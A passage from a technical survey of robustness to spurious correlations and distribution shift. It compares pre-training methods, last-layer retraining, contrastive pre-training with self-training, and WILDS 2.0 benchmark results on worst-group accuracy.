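| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 1.2 million | 70.1% | 81.2% | 47.9% | 74.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Barlow Twins | 1.2 million | 67.3% | 88.3% | 46.2% | 74.7% |
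| ViT-B | Supervised | 1.2 million | 51.2% | 80.4% | 40.4% | 70.1% |
| ViT-B | DINO | 1.2 million | 63.9% | 90.2% | 43.4% | 72.4% |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 14 million | 69.9% | 87.2% | 47.5% | 69.1% |
| ViT-B | Instagram hashtags | 3.6 billion | 82.7% | 87.5% | 48.7% | 72.5% |
| ViT-B | CLIP, with captions | 400 million | 40.4% | 78.2% | 42.2% | 68.8% |
| ViT-B | CLIP, with captions | 2.3 billion | 39.6% | 75.5% | 49.2% | 69.1% |

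The first six rows allow a fair comparison because the images are the same and only the method differs within each architecture. Yang and colleagues concluded that supervised pre-training mostly beats self-supervised pre-training. It led on both datasets with a ResNet-50 and ERM, but DINO led in all four columns with a ViT-B, by 12.7 points on Waterbirds with ERM.

The supervised lead on Waterbirds is also fragile. When the researchers chose settings by accuracy on the worst class instead of the worst group, the supervised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy with ERM dropped from 76.5% to 67.0%, below all three self-supervised versions. In their main experiments, repeated ERM runs on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 4.7 points. In a similar ResNet-50 comparison on four datasets, Izmailov and colleagues found that supervised pre-training was best but self-supervised methods were highly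 competitive. These results don't support choosing between supervised and self-supervised pre-training based on worst-group accuracy alone.

More pre-training data made a larger difference. Increasing the supervised ViT-B's pre-training set from 1.2 million images to 14 million and then to 3.6 billion raised worst-group accuracy from 51.2% to 82.7% on Waterbirds, but only from 40.4% to 48.7% on CheXpert. A plausible reason for the gap is that web photographs include many birds and few X-rays. These encoders all learned from class labels or hashtags, so the comparison doesn't show how more data affects a self-supervised encoder.

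The two CLIP encoders did worst on Waterbirds despite their large training sets. Fine-tuning may be partly responsible, since the paper lists no separate settings for vision transformers. The table also includes no other method trained on CLIP's data, so we can't use it to separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

Retraining the last layer narrowed the gap between the best and worst encoders from 43 points to 15 on Waterbirds and from 19 to 6 on CheXpert. Much of the difference between encoders after ERM therefore came from how the last layer weighted their features.

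### Whether the core feature is present and whether the classifier uses it

Low worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds can mean that the features contain too little information about the bird, or that the last layer gives too much weight to the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed how to tell these apart in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They fine-tuned an ImageNet encoder on versions of the dataset with different correlations between bird and background, then evaluated it on the ordinary test photographs and on the same birds against plain grey.

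| Training birds on their usual background | Worst group, ordinary photographs | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network trained without minority examples recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. It had the features it needed, but a misleading background outweighed them.

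The remedy they proposed, deep feature reweighting, follows directly:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary training set.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take held-out images with group labels and keep equal numbers from every group.
4. Fit a new last layer on their features by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

They repeated the last two steps on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. On Waterbirds, the smallest validation group has 133 images, so each full-sized balanced subset contains only 532 images.

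| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, retrained | Average, ERM | Average, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On CelebA, retraining one layer raised worst-group accuracy by 41 points, about as much as Sagawa and colleagues gained with group DRO. Izmailov and colleagues then asked whether group DRO learns better features or only a better last layer. On Waterbirds, group DRO initially had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for ERM. After they retrained the last layer of both networks on balanced data, group DRO scored 90.0% and ERM 91.1%. Across all their datasets, no method designed for group robustness beat ERM by more than one or two points after retraining, so nearly all of group DRO's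 advantage had been in the last layer.

*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) found that pre-trained features contain spurious components, and that removing them with linear methods raises the worst-group accuracy of linear classifiers.

Whether the last layer is the weak point depends on the kind of shift. Yang and colleagues sorted their datasets by the main kind of shift and compared balanced training of the encoder with balanced training of the classifier. For spurious correlations, balancing the classifier improved worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing the encoder changed it by −0.3. For datasets in which some attributes were rare but did not predict the label, balancing the classifier made no difference and balancing the encoder added 1.1 points. Neither helped when the test set contained attributes absent from training.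 Cohen-Wang and colleagues would expect pre-training to help in this last case, because the failure is one of extrapolation. The results on NICO++, a set of photographs in which some combinations of object and setting have no training images, fit this expectation. With the supervised ViT-B and ERM, worst-group accuracy rose from 20% to 48% and then 50% as the pre-training data grew. These figures are rough, because each of the roughly 360 groups has only about 50 test images.

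### When a balanced last layer is not enough

Retraining the last layer can only reweight the features an encoder has already learned. Hamidieh and colleagues found that retraining it on balanced data was not sufficient for their self-supervised encoders, unlike supervised ones. With SimCLR pre-trained only on the Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was 43.8%. Yang and colleagues reached 81.2% with a SimCLR encoder pre-trained on ImageNet, after fine-tuning it and retraining the last layer. The larger pre-training set and the fine-tuning on labelled birds may both have contributed to the difference.

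Supervised training favors features that separate the classes, so a few exceptions to the spurious correlation are often enough for a network to learn the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this without pre-training, on images that placed a 0 or a 1 above a harder picture. When the 0 or 1 predicted the label perfectly, the network's predictions ignored the harder picture and were wrong for every example in the worst group. A balanced probe could still read the harder picture from the features when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When 1% of the training images broke the correlation, the probe did nearly as well on all three kinds of picture as a network trained on the harder picture alone.

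Self-supervised training has no labels to push the encoder towards bird features, and random crops can favour the background. A small dataset also gives the encoder little other opportunity to learn bird features. SimSiam's probe had near-chance average accuracy on Waterbirds, so a new last layer had few useful features to reweight. By contrast, Kirichenko and colleagues' ERM network had high average accuracy but low worst-group accuracy, and retraining the last layer closed most of the gap.

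Another problem is that the validation data may lack a group entirely. In CXR-14, a set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain as treatment. A classifier that relies on the drain does well on treated patients and worse on untreated ones. Izmailov and colleagues had 204 validation images of the condition without a drain and 300 with one, but none of a drain in a patient without the condition, so they could not build a set in which the drain was uninformative. Fitting the last layer on all the validation images worked best, but the improvement was smaller and less consistent than on the other datasets.

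### Fine-tuning on 64 images

If pre-training handles extrapolation, the labelled set may not need to be large or varied, only free of bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA. They took photographs of women and used an image-editing model to give each a copy with the opposite hair colour, keeping only the changes inside the hair region. Age, pose and hairstyle therefore could not predict the label. They then fine-tuned CLIP on 64 of these images, half of them edited.

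The resulting model had high average and worst-group accuracy. The same encoder fine-tuned on all of CelebA, with more than 160,000 images, did little better on the worst group than models trained from scratch with similar average accuracy. Training from scratch on the edited images also reduced the bias, but needed many more of them to reach comparable accuracy.

Fine-tuning only on women can improve accuracy on blond men because gender cannot predict hair colour in such a set, so fine-tuning does not teach the model to use it. The model must then extrapolate to men, and the pre-trained model did this better than models trained from scratch. A set of unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also produced an accurate and robust model, so the editing was not essential.

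The CLIP result is limited evidence about self-supervised encoders, because CLIP had learned from captions and the researchers initialised its classifier with the words "blond" and "non-blond", which gave the model information about the task before it saw any labelled image. The whole procedure also used far more than 64 labels, because the researchers chose the training settings by averaging over 32 sets of that size drawn from a pool of 16,000 images.

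Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined pre-training with bias correction on satellite images, using labelled data from 2002 to 2012, target data from 2016 and 2017, and regions of the world as groups. CLIP pre-training and last-layer retraining each raised worst-region accuracy above the level expected from average accuracy, and using both raised it most. The two methods corrected errors on largely different images, which supports the view that they address different failures.

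### Working without group labels

Last-layer retraining still needs group labels, but only for a small set. Balancing the classes is easier, but it works only if the held-out data already breaks the correlation. Yang and colleagues' results show the difference in worst-group accuracy. They used a ResNet-50 for the two image datasets and BERT, a pre-trained language model, for CivilComments.

| Dataset | ERM | Last layer retrained, classes balanced | Last layer retrained, groups balanced |
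|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 73.7% | 90.4% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 64.4% | 69.6% |

In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. A similar method that retrained on class-balanced training images, where bird type still correlates with background, reached only 76.3%. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men and 2,874 blond women, so blond men remain rare even when the classes are balanced. The results in the last column are slightly inflated because the researchers used test accuracy to choose the settings, but this is unlikely to explain a 17-point gap on CelebA.

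The same distinction matters for the claim that self-supervised encoders tolerate imbalance better than supervised ones. Hamidieh and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Hong Liu, HaoChen and colleagues for this claim. Training without class labels doesn't directly reward an encoder for favouring the common classes. But the encoder can still favour the background, even when every group is the same size, so tolerance of imbalance doesn't imply high worst-group accuracy under a spurious correlation.

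A self-supervised encoder might also help find the minority examples. If its features show the background more clearly than the bird, a strongly regularised probe trained on biased labels will classify mostly by background, and many of its mistakes will be minority images. *Correct-N-Contrast* uses an ERM model's predictions in much the same way. The probe should work less well for this purpose with an encoder that represents birds clearly, because it would then make few such mistakes.

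Practitioners without group labels also need a rule for choosing which trained model to keep. Yang and colleagues compared several rules with the ideal choice, the model with the highest worst-group test accuracy. Averaged over 12 datasets, choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class fell 2.4 points short of the ideal in worst-group accuracy, while choosing by overall accuracy fell 10.2 points short. On CheXpert, where about 90% of the images belong to one class, the gaps were 0.4 and 30.9 points.

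## Contrastive pre-training followed by self-training

Retraining the last layer works well when the encoder already represents the core feature, but it needs labelled data that breaks the spurious correlation. Self-training on unlabelled target data might reweight the features without such labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, ran contrastive pre-training followed by self-training and found that this gave higher average accuracy on target data than either technique alone. They explained the result with a small mathematical model, which we can also use to calculate worst-group accuracy.

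### Results with and without a shift

The combined method has three steps:

1. Pool the source and target images and pre-train an encoder on them with SwAV, ignoring all labels.
2. Train a classifier on the source labels, starting from this encoder.
3. Continue with FixMatch, which pseudo-labels the target images while still training on the labelled source images.

For CIFAR-10, whose images are too small for SwAV's crops, SimCLR replaced SwAV. All the networks started from random weights.

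The table gives average accuracy on the target data. The first four datasets come from ImageNet, and their source and target data contain different subclasses of the same broad classes. In FMoW, the source is older satellite images and the target is newer ones. VisDA uses synthetic renderings as the source and photographs as the target, while Office-Home uses product pictures as the source and other styles, such as clip art, as the target. In the last row, the source is CIFAR-10 and the target is ImageNet pictures shrunk to the same size.

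| Dataset | ERM | Self-training | Contrastive pre-training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 60.3% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 82.2% |
| Nonliving-26 | 45.5% | 56.8% | 57.0% | 62.2% |
| Entity-13 | 68.3% | 77.9% | 76.6% | 81.8% |
| Entity-30 | 55.8% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 72.0% |
| FMoW | 56.5% | 56.8% | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| VisDA | 20.9% | 38.0% | 63.5% | 70.1% |
| Office-Home | 9.5% | 10.5% | 22.6% | 27.1% |
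| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | 74.3% | 78.2% | 77.5% | 79.9% |
| Mean | 48.9% | 57.0% | 62.4% | 67.6% |

The combination did best on every dataset, beating the better single technique by about 2 to 8 points. Contrastive pre-training alone averaged 5.4 points higher than self-training alone, but most of that gap comes from VisDA and Office-Home. On the other six datasets, the mean gap is under one point.

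Without a distribution shift, adding self-training to contrastive pre-training helped very little. Garg and colleagues kept the labels of 10% of the source images, used the source images without labels for pre-training and self-training, and tested on held-out source images. Contrastive pre-training alone reached 79.3% accuracy, and the combination reached 80.1%. Accuracy with both techniques was only 50% on Office-Home and 44% on FMoW, so a lack of room for improvement can't be the whole reason.

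The researchers also repeated the experiment with an encoder pre-trained on source images alone. The means below are over the same eight datasets.

| Images used in pre-training | Trained on source labels | Then self-trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 57.0% |
| Source only | 54.1% | 60.4% |
| Source and target | 62.4% | 67.6% |

Adding target images to pre-training raised accuracy by 8.3 points before self-training and by 7.2 points after it. The same images therefore helped both in pre-training and as pseudo-labelled examples. These benefits overlap somewhat, since self-training added 8.1 points to a network with no pre-training but only 5.2 to one pre-trained on both sets. Target images raised the pre-trained classifier's accuracy from 33% to 63% on VisDA but made no difference on CIFAR-10.

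### A model in which self-training fails on its own

In Garg and colleagues' model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature has the value γy, where the margin γ is 0.5. There are also twenty spurious dimensions. In the source data, each of them equals y, so they predict the label perfectly and are twice as large as the core feature. In the target data, each is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_sp = 1. (Four further dimensions contain only noise.)

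ERM on the source data gives the core feature a weight of 0.5 and each spurious dimension a weight of 1. For a source input of class +1, the core feature therefore contributes 0.25 to the score and the spurious dimensions contribute 20. On a target input, the core feature still contributes 0.25 in the right direction, but the spurious dimensions add noise with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. With d spurious dimensions and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracy is:

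target accuracy = Φ(γ² / (σ_sp √d)) = Φ(0.056) ≈ 52%

Infinitely many source labels would not improve this, since the formula already assumes them.

Self-training then makes the classifier worse. The algorithm, which Chen and colleagues analysed, minimises the loss exp(−|t|) for a score t, with weights of length one. This loss is lower for scores further from zero, whether or not the predictions are correct. In this model, a classifier that uses only the core feature is right about every target input, but its scores are always ±0.5, so its loss is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. A classifier that uses only the spurious dimensions is right half the time, but its scores follow a standard normal distribution and are usually further from zero, so its average loss is 0.52.

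The perfect classifier is still a local minimum, so self-training can reach it from a good enough start. Calculating the loss for the classifiers in between shows that the starting classifier must classify roughly 92% of target inputs correctly. ERM starts at 52%, and self-training lowers this to 50%.

Garg and colleagues proved when self-training succeeds or fails after ERM:

- If σ_sp ≥ 1 and γ ≤ 1/(2√σ_sp), target accuracy falls to 50%.
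- If γ ≥ σ_sp, it rises to 100%.

The example, with γ = 0.5 and σ_sp = 1, lies exactly on the limit for failure. The theorem leaves a wide range undecided. At σ_sp = 4, it predicts failure up to γ = 0.25 and success only from γ = 4 upward. Garg and colleagues say that their proof is loose, and a simple argument suggests that the real boundary is close to γ = σ_sp. When a classifier relies almost entirely on the spurious dimensions, its loss falls as its scores spread further from zero. For the same weight, the core feature adds a variance of γ² and a spurious direction adds σ_sp², so self-training strengthens whichever adds more variance.

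When the spurious feature is this strong in the source data, any classifier trained directly on source labels relies on it too heavily to meet the conditions of Chen and colleagues' theorem.

### What the contrastive features change

The model's contrastive stage uses Barlow Twins, which keeps features uncorrelated with one another, to train a linear encoder on half source and half target data. Augmentation multiplies each input dimension by its own random number between 0 and 1, so it treats core and spurious dimensions alike.

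Write c for the core value and s for the sum of the spurious dimensions divided by √20. If the core direction is spread evenly over its five input dimensions, the solution has two features that contain c or s:

feature 1 = 0.71c + 0.53s

feature 2 = 4.88c − 0.59s

ERM gives c about a ninth of the weight it gives s, whereas both features weight c more heavily than s. Feature 1 captures what c and s have in common in the source half of the pool. Feature 2 has to be uncorrelated with feature 1, so it captures how c and s differ. The encoder can learn this difference because c and s vary independently in the target half. The values below are for an input of class +1.

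| Feature | Value in source data | Mean in target data | Standard deviation in target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2.72 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Feature 2 | −0.20 | 2.44 | 0.59 |

Feature 2 alone would classify almost every target input correctly. But in the source data its two terms nearly cancel, so a linear probe trained on source labels relies almost entirely on feature 1 and gives feature 2 a small negative weight. The probe's target accuracy is 62%, better than ERM but far below what the features allow.

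Feature 2 separates the target classes widely, so giving it more weight makes the classifier more confident and more accurate. For self-training to work on these features, the starting classifier needs a target accuracy of only about 58%, instead of 92%. The probe narrowly meets that requirement, and self-training then shifts its weight to feature 2 until the accuracy is close to 100%. Garg and colleagues found the same ordering of methods in simulations, and proved that contrastive pre-training favours the core feature whenever σ_sp is large enough.

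We can also calculate accuracy by group from the model. An input is conflicting if its spurious dimensions add up to the sign of the wrong class. Half of the target inputs are conflicting. A classifier that gives s a positive weight is always right about the other half, so its accuracy on the conflicting half is twice its average accuracy, minus 100%.

| Method | Average target accuracy | Accuracy on conflicting inputs |
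|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52% | 4% |
| ERM, then self-training | 50% | 0% |
| Contrastive pre-training | 62% | 24% |
| Contrastive pre-training, then self-training | about 100% | about 100% |

In this model, pre-training and self-training rescue the worst group only when combined, and only if the unlabelled data breaks the correlation between c and s. In the source data, c and s always rise and fall together, so an encoder pre-trained only on source inputs could not learn feature 2. This fits the lower accuracy of the source-only encoders in the experiments.

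The model may also explain why the combination adds so little without a shift. The labelled examples then come from the same distribution as the test data, so a classifier can learn from the labels which features are useful there. In a simulation with 100 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled inputs from the target distribution, self-training improved little on contrastive pre-training.

### Better features and better transfer

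Garg and colleagues checked this account on the real datasets by freezing each trained network and fitting two linear probes to its features. One probe learned from labelled target images, so its accuracy is an upper limit for a linear classifier on those features. The other learned from source labels, and the difference between the two probes' accuracies measures how much is lost in the transfer from source to target.

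Contrastive pre-training raised the ceiling by about 14 points on average across the datasets. Self-training changed the ceiling only slightly, but it made the source-trained probe considerably more accurate, with or without pre-training. With contrastive pre-training alone, the source-trained probe still fell well short of the ceiling. Shen and colleagues proved that such a probe transfers well if augmentation connects the domains in the right way, but Garg and colleagues suggest that real augmentations don't completely hide the spurious features.

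The mathematical model explains the better transfer but not the higher ceiling. Its inputs already contain the core feature in a form that a linear classifier can use, so a probe trained on target labels would be perfect even without pre-training. A deep network's encoder first has to learn to extract the core feature from pixels, and ERM on source images may do this poorly.

The 14-point difference seems to conflict with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that ERM features are often good enough and only the last layer needs retraining. But their main experiments started from an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet, whereas Garg and colleagues' ERM networks were trained only on the source images. Further contrastive pre-training has less to add when the encoder already represents the core feature well.

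Self-training can also damage good features if it updates the whole network. Garg and colleagues tried this with a small nonlinear network on data from their model, and accuracy fell by at least 7 points because the network memorised confident but wrong pseudo-labels. Self-training improved on contrastive pre-training by more than 20 points when they added FixMatch's confidence threshold and distorted copies and kept training on the labelled source data. Noisy Student also uses noise and human labels, which may offer some of the same protection.

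### Evidence on groups

For real images, Garg and colleagues report only averages over each target dataset. They do this even for FMoW, which has a standard group measure, accuracy on the world region where the classifier does worst. Adding self-training to contrastive pre-training raised average accuracy on FMoW by 3.5 points, but that gain could have come from regions where the classifier was already good.

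The experiments also don't include the usual setting for worst-group accuracy, where the labelled and unlabelled data share the same spurious correlation and a few examples break it. The four ImageNet-based datasets replace every subclass with a new one, which differs from having a rare group in the training data. In the mathematical model, the spurious dimensions are pure noise in the target data. If 95% of the unlabelled birds were on their usual backgrounds, pre-training would have much less variation to help separate bird from background.

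Garg and colleagues also assume that each class is as common in the target data as in the source data. This is roughly true of Waterbirds and CelebA, but it would be false for a hospital that treats more advanced cases than the one that supplied the labels. The networks also started from random weights, so the gains may differ for a practitioner who starts from a large public encoder.

Later work covers parts of the sequence. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) presents self-training as a simple and strong baseline for large pre-trained vision encoders, but focuses on overall performance. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) pools source and target data for contrastive learning, adds a loss that makes the two domains harder to tell apart, and fits a predictor to the frozen features using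 source labels. It then applies the predictor to the target data without self-training. Liu and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy with pre-trained encoders and pseudo-labels, but their pseudo-labels came from a different model and were never revised.

A gain in average accuracy under one shift does not reliably predict how self-training will affect groups under another. In *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, Tent raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy on heavily corrupted ImageNet images from 18.0% to 43.1% but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

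The closest group-level test on a contrastively pre-trained encoder uses CLIP, which can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird". *Spurious Feature Eraser* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) evaluated test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which adapts CLIP to one test image at a time. TPT takes random crops of the image, keeps those CLIP classifies most confidently, and adjusts the numerical form of the phrase to make the average prediction across them more confident. Like self-training, it reinforces the model's own confident predictions.

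Two of the datasets consist of AI-generated pictures of animals in unusual places, such as camels on grassland and spiders on a beach. The last column of the table is for CLIP without TPT, on images with the background removed.

| Dataset | CLIP, average | CLIP, worst group | TPT, average | TPT, worst group | Background removed, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.7% | 40.0% | 66.9% | 34.4% | 51.5% |
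| Camels and deer | 83.2% | 66.4% | 77.7% | 55.3% | 87.2% |
| Spiders and crabs | 66.0% | 42.0% | 83.5% | 72.5% | 90.4% |

TPT lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points on Waterbirds and by 11 on camels and deer, but raised it by 30 on spiders and crabs. Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to TPT's choice of crops. The method relies on high-confidence crops showing the object, but CLIP can be more confident about a patch of desert than about the animal standing in it.

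Starting accuracy did not predict which group would gain. The camel and deer group started at 66% and lost accuracy, while the spider and crab group started at 42% and gained the most. In Garg and colleagues' model, by contrast, a more accurate start makes success more likely, but the procedures are very different. TPT uses no source labels, changes only the phrase, and handles each image separately, so correct labels cannot spread from one image to another.

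Removing the background raised worst-group accuracy on all three datasets, so CLIP's features contained more information about the animals than its predictions used. Ma and colleagues' own method uses this extra information by adjusting the phrase until CLIP's prediction is uncertain when the input is only the background. With this method, worst-group accuracy was 65.3% on Waterbirds, 91.6% on camels and deer, and 94.7% on spiders and crabs. In these tests, a segmentation model marked the background, so the method had information that ordinary self-training lacks about which part of the image was spurious.

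A larger encoder still needed such help. On Waterbirds, a larger version of CLIP averaged 83.7% accuracy, 16 points above the smaller one, but its worst-group accuracy was 7 points lower, at 32.9%. Self-training from the larger model would therefore start with pseudo-labels that are more accurate overall but less accurate for the group that most needs correction.

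## Results on eight real-world datasets

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues compared ERM with self-training and self-supervised pre-training on eight datasets from WILDS 2.0, their extension of the WILDS benchmark with unlabelled data, in more than 600 training runs. On four of the datasets, they scored models on a group where the models perform poorly. They scored FMoW, one of the four, by its worst region, unlike Garg and colleagues. Noisy Student clearly raised the score on FMoW, but neither it nor self-supervised pre-training clearly raised the score on the other three.

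### What each dataset scores

| Dataset | Task | Unlabelled examples used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | Land use in satellite images | 173,208 from the test years | Accuracy in the worst of five world regions |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of online comments | 1,551,515 other comments | Accuracy on the worst of 16 groups |
| Amazon | Star rating of a product review | 268,761 by the test reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile |
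| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area in a satellite image | About 55,000 from the test countries | Lower of the urban and rural correlations |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour in a tissue slide | 600,030 from the test hospital | Average accuracy |
| iWildCam | Animal species in a camera-trap photo | 819,120 from other cameras | Macro F1 |
| GlobalWheat | Position of wheat heads in a field photo | 8,997 from the test sessions | Accuracy averaged over imaging sessions |
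| OGB-MolPCBA | Biological activity of a molecule | 517,048 with the test scaffolds | Average precision |

Each group in CivilComments combines a label with one of eight identities that a comment may mention, such as Muslim or female. Macro F1 averages F1 scores across species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one, but the average can still be high when a model fails on one species.

For each method and dataset, the researchers tried 10 random combinations of settings, kept the one that scored best on labelled validation data, and repeated it 3 to 10 times. The validation data usually comes from a different distribution than the training and test data. On FMoW, for example, the training images date from 2002 to 2013, the validation images from 2013 to 2016 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. The researchers trained ERM on the same strongly distorted images as the other methods,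 so the benefit of distortion alone does not count as a benefit of unlabelled data. They gave methods that used unlabelled data about twice as much computation as ERM.

The Noisy Student runs were simpler than Xie and colleagues' original. They used two rounds, hard pseudo-labels and no stochastic depth, and kept every unlabelled image regardless of the teacher's confidence.

### Scores for the worst-served groups

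The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each score across runs. The last column reports results for SwAV on the two satellite datasets and masked language modelling on the two text datasets.

| Dataset | ERM | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Self-supervised pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 34.8% ± 1.5 | 33.7% ± 0.2 | 32.1% ± 2.0 | 37.8% ± 0.6 | 36.3% ± 1.0 |
| CivilComments | 66.6% ± 1.6 | 66.9% ± 2.6 | not run | not run | 65.7% ± 2.3 |
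| Amazon | 54.2% ± 0.8 | 52.3% ± 1.1 | not run | not run | 53.9% ± 0.7 |
| PovertyMap | 0.49 ± 0.06 | not run | 0.30 ± 0.11 | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.45 ± 0.05 |

On FMoW, a model's accuracy was 55.7% in the Americas and 32.3% in Africa, according to *WILDS ICML*, a set of slides on the original benchmark. Noisy Student's gain of 3.0 points is about three standard errors even if each method had only three runs, the fewest in the benchmark. SwAV's gain of 1.5 points is less certain. Its encoder also started from ImageNet weights, so the result measures what further pre-training on satellite images adds to an already good encoder. Garg and colleagues gained five points of average accuracy on FMoW from contrastive pre-training that started from random weights.

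On CivilComments, the differences are well within the variation between runs. Pseudo-Label raised average accuracy from 89.8% to 90.3%, and its 0.3-point gain in worst-group accuracy is too small to distinguish from chance.

On Amazon, Pseudo-Label lowered average accuracy by only 0.4 points but lowered the tenth-percentile score by 1.9. This score is coarse because the test set has 75 reviews per reviewer. One more correct prediction raises a reviewer's accuracy by 1.3 points, which is more than the gap between ERM and masked language modelling. Still, chance doesn't fully explain the low scores. If the model were equally accurate for every reviewer, at its average of 72%, chance would put the tenth percentile near 65%, well above the observed 54%.

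PovertyMap is a regression task, scored by the correlation between predicted and measured wealth. Every method that used unlabelled data did worse than ERM. Scores vary widely between runs, probably partly because the runs divide the countries into training and test sets in five different ways. Noisy Student's deficit of 0.07 is therefore weak evidence of harm, but FixMatch's deficit of 0.19 is harder to attribute to chance.

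### Camelyon17 and the other averages

The largest gains in the benchmark came on Camelyon17, where average accuracy was 82.0% for ERM, 86.7% for Noisy Student and 91.4% for SwAV. These averages come from patches cut from ten slides at one new hospital, so they do not show whether accuracy improved for every kind of patient. ERM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.4 points across runs, so even with ten runs per method, the most in the benchmark, Noisy Student's lead would be only about two standard errors. SwAV's lead is much more certain. Both methods also cut the standard deviation to about two points, which matters to a hospital that will use only one trained model.

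On the remaining three datasets, no method beat ERM. Noisy Student came close on all of them, with 32.1 against ERM's 32.2 on iWildCam, 49.3 against 50.5 on GlobalWheat and 27.5 against 28.3 on OGB-MolPCBA. Pseudo-Label scored almost eight points below ERM on GlobalWheat and almost nine below on OGB-MolPCBA.

### How much true labels would have added

In four datasets, the researchers had hidden the labels of the "unlabelled" examples. Training with ERM after restoring those labels shows how well a model could perform with perfect pseudo-labels.

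| Dataset | ERM | ERM with true labels added | Gain from true labels | Best gain from self-training or self-supervised pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 34.8% | 58.7% | 23.9 | 3.0 |
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 32.2 | 44.0 | 11.8 | −0.1 |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 69.4% | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Amazon | 54.2% | 56.4% | 2.2 | −0.3 |

On FMoW, Noisy Student achieved about 13% of the gain that true labels for the unlabeled images would have given. Those images were clearly useful for the worst region, so most of the shortfall came from not knowing their labels.

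On CivilComments, by contrast, adding true labels for 1.55 million more comments made the labelled set almost seven times larger but raised worst-group accuracy by only 2.8 points and average accuracy by 0.1. Missing labels are therefore not the main obstacle on this dataset. In Nam and colleagues' experiments, group DRO reached almost the same worst-group accuracy (69.1%) without any additional comments, even though their ERM baseline was lower.

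The Amazon results also depended on whose reviews were labeled. The 268,761 hidden ratings in the table came from the test reviewers. When Sagawa and colleagues instead used 2.9 million ratings by other reviewers, the tenth-percentile score was 54.7%, only half a point above ERM. One possible reason is that reviewers use the star scale differently, so a model learns more from a person's own ratings than from other people's. But the two runs used similar amounts of computation, so the model saw each review in the larger set fewer times, which may also explain the small gain.

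A method that gave more weight to the worst group could raise worst-group accuracy above these figures with the same labels.

### The role of image distortions

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that Noisy Student, FixMatch and SwAV are limited by their reliance on distortions, which are well developed for photographs but not for text or molecules. The only clear successes were in image classification. Shifting or cropping a GlobalWheat photograph would also move the wheat heads that the model has to locate, so the researchers ran Noisy Student there without distortions, leaving dropout as the only noise. They did the same for molecules.

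On the text datasets, CivilComments and Amazon, Pseudo-Label ran without the noise that produced most of Noisy Student's gain on ImageNet. The results on these datasets are therefore evidence about a weaker kind of self-training, and they do not show how a version with good text distortions would affect worst-group accuracy.

Much of the improvement on Camelyon17 came from distortions. Adding them to ERM raised its average accuracy by 11 points, from 70.8%, before the model used any unlabelled data. Noisy Student then added less than half as much. The distortions include random colour changes, which imitate the differences in staining between hospitals. On FMoW, where no simple distortion imitates the difference between regions, adding them to ERM gained only 1.1 points.

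Good distortions are not enough, however. The iWildCam runs used the same ones as FMoW and Camelyon17, and gained nothing from unlabelled data.

### Further pre-training on text

Masked language modelling trains a model to predict selected words or word fragments in a text, most of which are hidden. Sagawa and colleagues took DistilBERT, a small language model already trained this way on general text, and continued this training on the unlabelled comments or reviews before training on the labels. They ran 1,000 steps of 8,192 texts each, which is about five passes over the comments or thirty over the reviews.

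Earlier work found that such further pre-training helps, and Sagawa and colleagues offer two reasons why it did not help here. First, online comments and reviews are closer to the model's original training data than the specialised material used in earlier studies, such as biomedical papers. Second, earlier studies tested models on a new subject area, whereas these datasets test them on a subpopulation.

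The average accuracies support the first reason. With further pre-training, average accuracy was 89.4% on CivilComments and 71.9% on Amazon, compared with 89.8% and 72.0% for ERM. If further pre-training had improved the model without helping the worst groups, we would expect these averages to be higher than ERM's. The researchers did not tune the pre-training stage for either this method or SwAV, so better settings might have helped more.

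### Why FixMatch lost where Noisy Student won

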